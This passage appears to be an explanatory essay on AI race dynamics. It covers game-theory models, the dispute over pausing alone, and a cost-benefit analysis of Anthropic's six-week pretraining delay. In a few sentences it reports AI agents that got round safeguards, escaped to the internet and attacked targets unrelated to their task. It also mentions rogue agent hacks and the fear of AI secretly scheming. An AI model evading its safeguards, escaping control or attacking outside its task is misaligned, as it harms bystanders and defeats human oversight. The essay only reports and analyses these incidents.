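Some people argue for racing without estimating the probability that China is racing: "Either China is racing or it isn't. If it is, we have to race to keep up. If it isn't, we will win easily. So race." This argument relies on dominance reasoning, which works only when the states don't depend on the act. Whether China races may depend on whether the United States does, so "China is racing" can't be a column in the table the way "the ice is thin" can.

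Game theory can model this as a choice each side makes between racing and holding back. In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer neither racing to both racing. In a **stag hunt**, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. (The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.) *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that has them alone can take something from the other. Using them is closer to a stag hunt if each side can retaliate.

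The same AI race can be either game, depending on L. Suppose extinction is a loss of 100, and its risk is 2% if both sides hold back, 10% if one races and 12% if both do. If only one side races, it wins; otherwise each side has an even chance of winning. The table gives one side's expected loss.

| | Rival's win loses 50: rival holds back | Rival's win loses 50: rival races | Rival's win loses 10: rival holds back | Rival's win loses 10: rival races |
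|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 26.5 | 55 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Race | 10 | 34 | 10 | 16.4 |

For example, if both hold back and a rival's win means a loss of 10, the expected loss is 2 + 0.98 × 0.5 × 10, or 6.9.

If a rival's win is half as bad as extinction, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each side whatever the other does, but each loses 34 if both race and only 26.5 if both hold back. If a rival's win is a tenth as bad as extinction, the game is a stag hunt, and holding back is the best response to a rival that holds back. With these figures, the game is a stag hunt when a rival's win is between about 4% and 16% as bad as extinction. Below that range, holding back is better even if the rival races.

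The remedies differ as well. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking its word, so promises don't work unless someone can enforce them. In the stag hunt, each side has a reason to keep a promise as long as it trusts the other to do so. If both sides in the stag hunt choose at the same time, holding back is better when the chance that the rival also holds back is above 46%. If one side can hold back first and let the other see it, the other's best reply is to hold back too.

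Researchers disagree about which game describes the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and finds that the two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma (also known as a stag hunt) and conclude that cooperation is achievable. In the table's terms, the two views may differ only about L and the risks, which could explain why both can seem reasonable.

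Predicting behaviour, though, depends on what the leaders themselves believe. If the risk of extinction is zero in every case, mutual restraint is no better for either side than a race between equals. A president who thinks that AI is safe won't see the situation as a stag hunt, however good the evidence that it is one. Persuading both governments that the danger is real could therefore change the game as well as their view of it.

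To trust an agreement, each side also needs a way to check that the other is complying. Sceptics often say that an agreement with China would need monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, answer that the two countries could instead give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Audits would make it hard for those companies to cheat, but they wouldn't reveal a secret project elsewhere, and each government would have to let inspectors near its most valuable secrets.

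### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

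A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The "enmity" e therefore measures how bad a rival's win is compared with a disaster, which is the same quantity as L.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n equal teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team wins anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

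**s = μ/(en)**

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose full safety. The risk of disaster otherwise is 1 − μ/(en), so it grows with the number of teams and with their enmity. Setting μ at 0.5, which means that taking risks matters more than skill, gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 83% |
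| 5 | 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% |

The last column shows, surprisingly, that more information makes the race more dangerous. When a leader can see a close rival behind it, it cuts safety to stay ahead. If its lead is at least e, it can maintain full safety. This is close to Decker's point that companies need a lead to take precautions, but it also means that a leader only slightly ahead is in a much worse position than one far ahead.

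The figures are not forecasts, because teams in the model cannot stop, talk or respond to one another over time, and a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The model's most useful lesson is about enmity, which people can change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If companies pledge half, and each considers the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls in effect to 0.625. For two teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, this lowers the risk in the table from 75% to 60%. Countries could try something similar by promising to share the benefits of AI with whoever comes second, but their rivals would have to believe the promise.

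In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading company gets ahead of it, both companies face a shared risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing can't last, because even a selfish company would rather wait for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research and more patient companies make restraint easier to sustain. Secret progress makes it harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

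Greater danger makes cooperation easier, as long as both companies recognise the danger. Information that is harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model helps here, because companies that can respond to each other can also reward restraint.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing through the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, which carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to serve the companies' joint interest, would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 4.1%. Competition for commercial leadership accounts for most of the difference. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, while leaving them free to race, would cut the risk only to 53.6%. If a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

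The 75% is an assumption, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose to race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that companies are racing too fast, but it does show how far a common rule could outperform one company's restraint if they are.

People may race even when they have little to gain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their taste for risk only partly explained their unsafe choices, which also depended on how the opponent had played and on fear of falling behind. No lives were at stake in the experiment, so real decision-makers may be more careful, but they also have far more to lose by coming second.

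### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 this became an argument about what careful companies and countries should do now. Alexander coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that they should stop whether or not anyone else does, and that worried employees should resign. He opposes SURA and prefers a worldwide pause, but thinks one probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback called Plan C. As Vitalik (2026) describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies most concerned about safety race to extend their lead. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and work on making one system safe, then release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

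On this view, stopping now would give up the lead that makes the later pause possible. Decker agrees, and thinks it would be especially wasteful while AI is nowhere near able to kill everyone. Decker also argues that a pause would never end, because nobody will be able to prove that AI is not secretly scheming. But a pause could end without proof, once the risk is below the break-even probability. Decker accepts a similar standard for language, where people manage well enough without being able to prove that they understand each other.

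Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win the race. Supporters of each argue that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good side, and that they should therefore hurry. If every side reasons like this, they all hurry. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a mutual pause was his first choice and a pause among the careful companies his second. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on one. That possibility matters a lot, because if the pause at the end never happens, Plan C is just a race.

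The AI Futures Project wants to pause first. In December 2026 Lifland proposed stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then pushing hard for an international slowdown. Under this proposal, development should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. It should then go as slowly as possible without losing, alongside efforts to slow China down. Staying ahead can't be enough, because the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks is needed.

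This is not SURA, because it includes a plan for what to do if the others continue. Irving's conditional pause has the same structure for a single company. Alexander wrote in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. The disagreement is about whether to stop before the other side has agreed to stop.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a six-month pause has a chance f of causing a joint slowdown that lowers extinction risk by 10 percentage points. If the pause doesn't cause one, the rival's chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points.

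| If the pause fails | Pausing first is better if f is above |
|---|---|
| The rival's win is a tenth as bad as extinction | 4.8% |
| The same, and the lost lead adds 1 point of extinction risk because the rival is less careful | 13% |
| The rival's win is half as bad as extinction | 20% |

In the first row, pausing gains f × 10 and loses (1 − f) × 5 × 0.1, so it breaks even when f is about 4.8%. These thresholds are low because a short pause gives up only part of a lead, while a joint slowdown would remove a lot of risk. They would be much higher if the lead were only six months. Here f is the extra chance of a deal that pausing creates, so pausing first gains nothing if the two countries would reach the same deal without it.

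Mowshowitz grants that Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably won't happen, but he expects that reasonable calls to stop will help even if the world ends up with Plan C. A few signs suggest that talks are possible. For example, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this but continued to support limits on chip exports to China. A hotline is much less than a joint slowdown, and none of these writers has a good estimate of f.

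The value of f also depends on who pauses. If the American government stopped every company at once, China would have clear evidence of restraint and a strong reason to talk. A pause by just one company would send much of its business to other American companies, and China would still face competition from them. That pause would mainly send a message to Washington and the company's domestic rivals.

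## Testing one decision: Anthropic's six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of making a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mostly to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the main paragraph of the announcement on LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

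Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

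### Amodei's reasons

In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

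In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. This is an argument from option value, and it depends on how much people learn in each extra week.

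In the November essay, Amodei also says he thinks the risk from AI depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects a view he recalls people holding in the past, that building AI was a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

The delay makes sense only if he is right that people's actions can change the chance of disaster. Otherwise, waiting would lose six weeks of benefits and gain nothing. But accepting his objection means estimating two probabilities instead of one, the chance of extinction if training starts in November and the chance if it starts in January. The decision depends on the difference between them. The paragraph that announces the delay gives no figure for either.

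Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the gap can be large. He agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei merely asserts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for future systems. If making superintelligence safe requires discoveries that nobody has made, six weeks of diligent work may hardly reduce the risk.

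### The act and its alternatives

Anthropic delayed one large training run while its other research continued, so "Anthropic paused" is too vague a description to evaluate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

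The obvious alternative was to start in November as planned. Anthropic could also have stopped all research on more capable models, as Irving proposed, until it saw whether rivals followed. Or it could have relied on waiting periods. Amodei promised in the same essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

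The waiting periods may matter more than the six-week training delay. The AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait after each new model would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They say the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

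Häggström would choose none of these. After the September essay, he compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down to 50. He corrects the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculates that six more generations of models, with a 14-day wait after each, would give humanity 84 extra days, and he would rather Anthropic abandoned the project. His objection is to Anthropic's choice from the full list of options, and it gives no reason to prefer a November start to a January one. His own principle, that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, favours January.

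### The losses and the break-even point

This illustrative calculation uses the assumptions made earlier for a one-year delay, which favour acceleration, and the further assumption that the six-week delay makes AI arrive exactly 42 days later. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 7.1 million people would die in that time.

| Deaths | Dangerous: a November start ends in extinction, which the delay would prevent | Safe: AI kills nobody, whenever training starts |
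|---|---|---|
| Start in November | 8.2 billion | 0 |
| Start in January | 7.1 million | 7.1 million |

Loss a is just under 8.2 billion and loss b is 7.1 million, so the break-even probability is 0.087%. The dangerous column covers only catastrophes that the delay would prevent, so to break even, the delay has to cut the risk of extinction by 0.087 percentage points.

That threshold is harder to meet when the starting risk is low. One reader of StanislavKrym's post recalled that Amodei usually puts the chance of disaster at 15% to 25%. If it is 20%, the delay needs to prevent one catastrophe in 230. If it is 1%, the delay needs to prevent about one in 11, which is a lot for six weeks. If the starting risk is below 0.087%, even a delay that removed all of it wouldn't be worth the deaths.

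The same arithmetic applies to other delays.

| Measure | How long it postpones powerful AI | Deaths in that time, at most | Risk it has to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay, as the AI Futures Project modelled it | 2 to 3 days | 340,000 to 510,000 | 0.004 to 0.006 points |
| 14-day wait after each model | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
| Training delay, if every day counts in full | 42 days | 7.1 million | 0.09 points |
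| 60-day wait after each model | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 62 to 124 million | 0.76 to 1.5 points |

Most of these figures are probably too high. If AI could prevent only a quarter of the deaths in those 42 days, the delay would need to remove just 0.02 points. If another company delivers the same cures on the original date, the patients waiting for Anthropic's cures lose nothing from the delay.

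### A shorter postponement may do less good

Some of the delay's benefit may shrink along with its harm, so the small harm in the first row isn't enough to establish that the delay is right. If the benefit comes from giving everyone more time before dangerous AI exists, a postponement of 2 to 3 days gives them only 2 to 3 more days.

The length of a delay affects the size of the gain or loss, but not whether the delay is worthwhile. If each year of delay removes 2 percentage points of risk, a six-week delay removes 0.23 points and needs to remove 0.09 to break even. A delay of two and a half days removes 0.014 points and needs to remove 0.005. In both cases the benefit is about 2.6 times the break-even figure. If a year of delay removed only half a point, neither delay would be worthwhile.

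Work on this particular model can help even if the rest of AI research barely slows. If Anthropic's engineers spend six weeks making the weights harder to steal, the weights are safer by six weeks' work. Waiting also helps if it gives the company better alignment methods that it can only apply from the start of training. Amodei gave these as the main reasons for the delay, so he can accept the 2-to-3-day estimate and still expect most of the benefit. But he would then have to show that Anthropic couldn't have done the work equally well while the model was training.

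The project's modelling counts against treating the delay as a step towards the extra year or two in the September essay. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would gain less time than that, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown anyway.

### What a rival gains

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. These short leads support the best argument against the delay, Decker's point about less careful companies catching up. According to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*, President Trump had rejected the September proposal as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy".

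The argument adds a column to the table for the case where the delay lets a less careful rival win and the rival's AI kills everyone. In that column, a November start loses nothing and a January start loses 8.2 billion lives. The delay is then worthwhile only if it removes at least about 0.09 percentage points more risk than it adds.

The reader who recalled Amodei's estimates also suggested that Amodei might see an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and 60% if anyone else in the race does. If "going badly" means extinction and the delay lowers Anthropic's chance of being first by 5 percentage points, the delay adds 1 percentage point of extinction risk (5% of the 20-point difference). That is more than ten times the loss from the 7.1 million deaths.

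| Postponement | Fall in Anthropic's chance of being first | Extra risk from a rival's AI | Weight on extinction | Risk the safety work has to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | none | 20 points | the living only | 0.09 points |
| 42 days | 5 points | 20 points | the living only | 1.09 points |
| 42 days | 5 points | 2 points | the living only | 0.19 points |
| 2 to 3 days | 0.3 points | 20 points | the living only | about 0.065 points |
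| 42 days | none | 20 points | 100 times as much | 0.0009 points |
| 42 days | 5 points | 20 points | 100 times as much | 1.0 point |

The fourth row scales the lost lead down with the postponement. Anyone who uses the 2-to-3-day estimate for the patients has to use it for the lead as well, since research that continues during the delay also keeps Anthropic close to where it would have been. A critic can't say that the delay does nothing for safety because it lasts only three days and then charge it with giving away six weeks. (Customers who switch to a rival while they wait for the new model are a separate loss, which does depend on the full six weeks.)

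How much lead Anthropic has to lose is uncertain. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks the company is really racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and that it plans to use its lead at that point for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If the six-week delay really set Anthropic back 42 days, it would use up the whole lead, while a setback of 2 or 3 days would use up perhaps a tenth.

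The last two rows include future generations. Giving extinction a hundred times the weight makes the deaths during the delay almost irrelevant, and someone who counted ten quadrillion future people would need the delay to lower the probability of extinction by only about one in 1.4 billion. But the extra weight applies equally to an extinction caused by a rival, so the argument about the lead is just as strong. For people who care mainly about the far future, the decision therefore depends on whether the delay makes extinction more or less likely overall, and not on the six weeks of lost cures. This is hard to judge, because any side effect on the race could outweigh such a small reduction in risk.

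The result also depends on how careful the company thinks it is. Another reader guessed that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic gets there first. If so, the delay could remove at most one percentage point of risk, which wouldn't offset the 1.09 points in the second row. The more careful a company believes it is, the less it expects a delay to achieve and the more it fears losing its lead. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he would see a smaller gap between the company and its rivals. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

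### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect status quo bias, the habit of preferring an arrangement because it already exists. When someone thinks changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask whether changing it in the other direction would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of their view.

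The quantity here is how long Anthropic works on safety before it starts training. A critic who thinks six more weeks is too long can be asked whether it would have been better to skip six weeks of the safety work Anthropic had already done and start in early October. Some advocates of acceleration would say yes, and they pass the test. A critic who says no has to explain why November was right. Anthropic presumably chose November because of its chips, staff and competitors, and it would be a coincidence if that date also balanced the lives at stake on each side.

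Supporters of the delay also have to explain why it should last six weeks and not twelve. One good answer is that the most useful work comes first. Suppose the first three weeks of work remove 0.1 points of risk, the next three remove 0.05 and the three after that remove 0.025. If each day of delay counts in full, the deaths from three weeks of delay are equivalent to 0.044 points of risk, so the first six weeks are worthwhile but the next three are not.

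Anyone who thinks the delay postpones AI by only 2 to 3 days can't give that answer. Three weeks would then lose only about 0.0026 points, and the same diminishing returns would justify about 18 weeks, unless losing customers or the lead is a reason to end the delay sooner. Amodei avoids some of the difficulty by tying the end of the delay to Anthropic's progress, so January is only the earliest date it could end. But he hasn't said how much progress would be enough.

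### What evidence would change the answer

Another objection is that the delay may not be real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, both rows of the table are the same and the delay neither saves nor loses anything. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Anthropic has started to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and they could settle this by checking what its computers did in December.

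The timing also invites suspicion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. That is some evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to do much commercial harm, though they may have been reacting to the rest of the essay, or to something else. It isn't evidence of how much safer the model will be, and a delay that profits the company can also save lives.

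Evidence about the safety work itself would be more useful. Anthropic could hire the same team of professional hackers to try to steal its weights before and after the six weeks, and could train small models with the old and new alignment methods and compare how often they misbehave. Neither test would measure the risk of extinction, but if the hackers got in as easily in January as in November, it would be hard to believe that the delay had prevented even one in 230 catastrophes. Anthropic would then have to extend the delay or admit that it had wasted the time.

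The rivals' behaviour could change the answer most. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, and this gave no sign that the company would slow down. Hours after the announcement, the heads of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent superintelligence can get. If the other companies also delay training by six weeks, Anthropic loses none of its lead, and the risk its safety work must remove to justify the delay falls from 1.09 points to 0.09. If they use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, and their models are more dangerous than its own by as much as that reader supposed, Anthropic should have started in November unless its safety work removed more than a full point.
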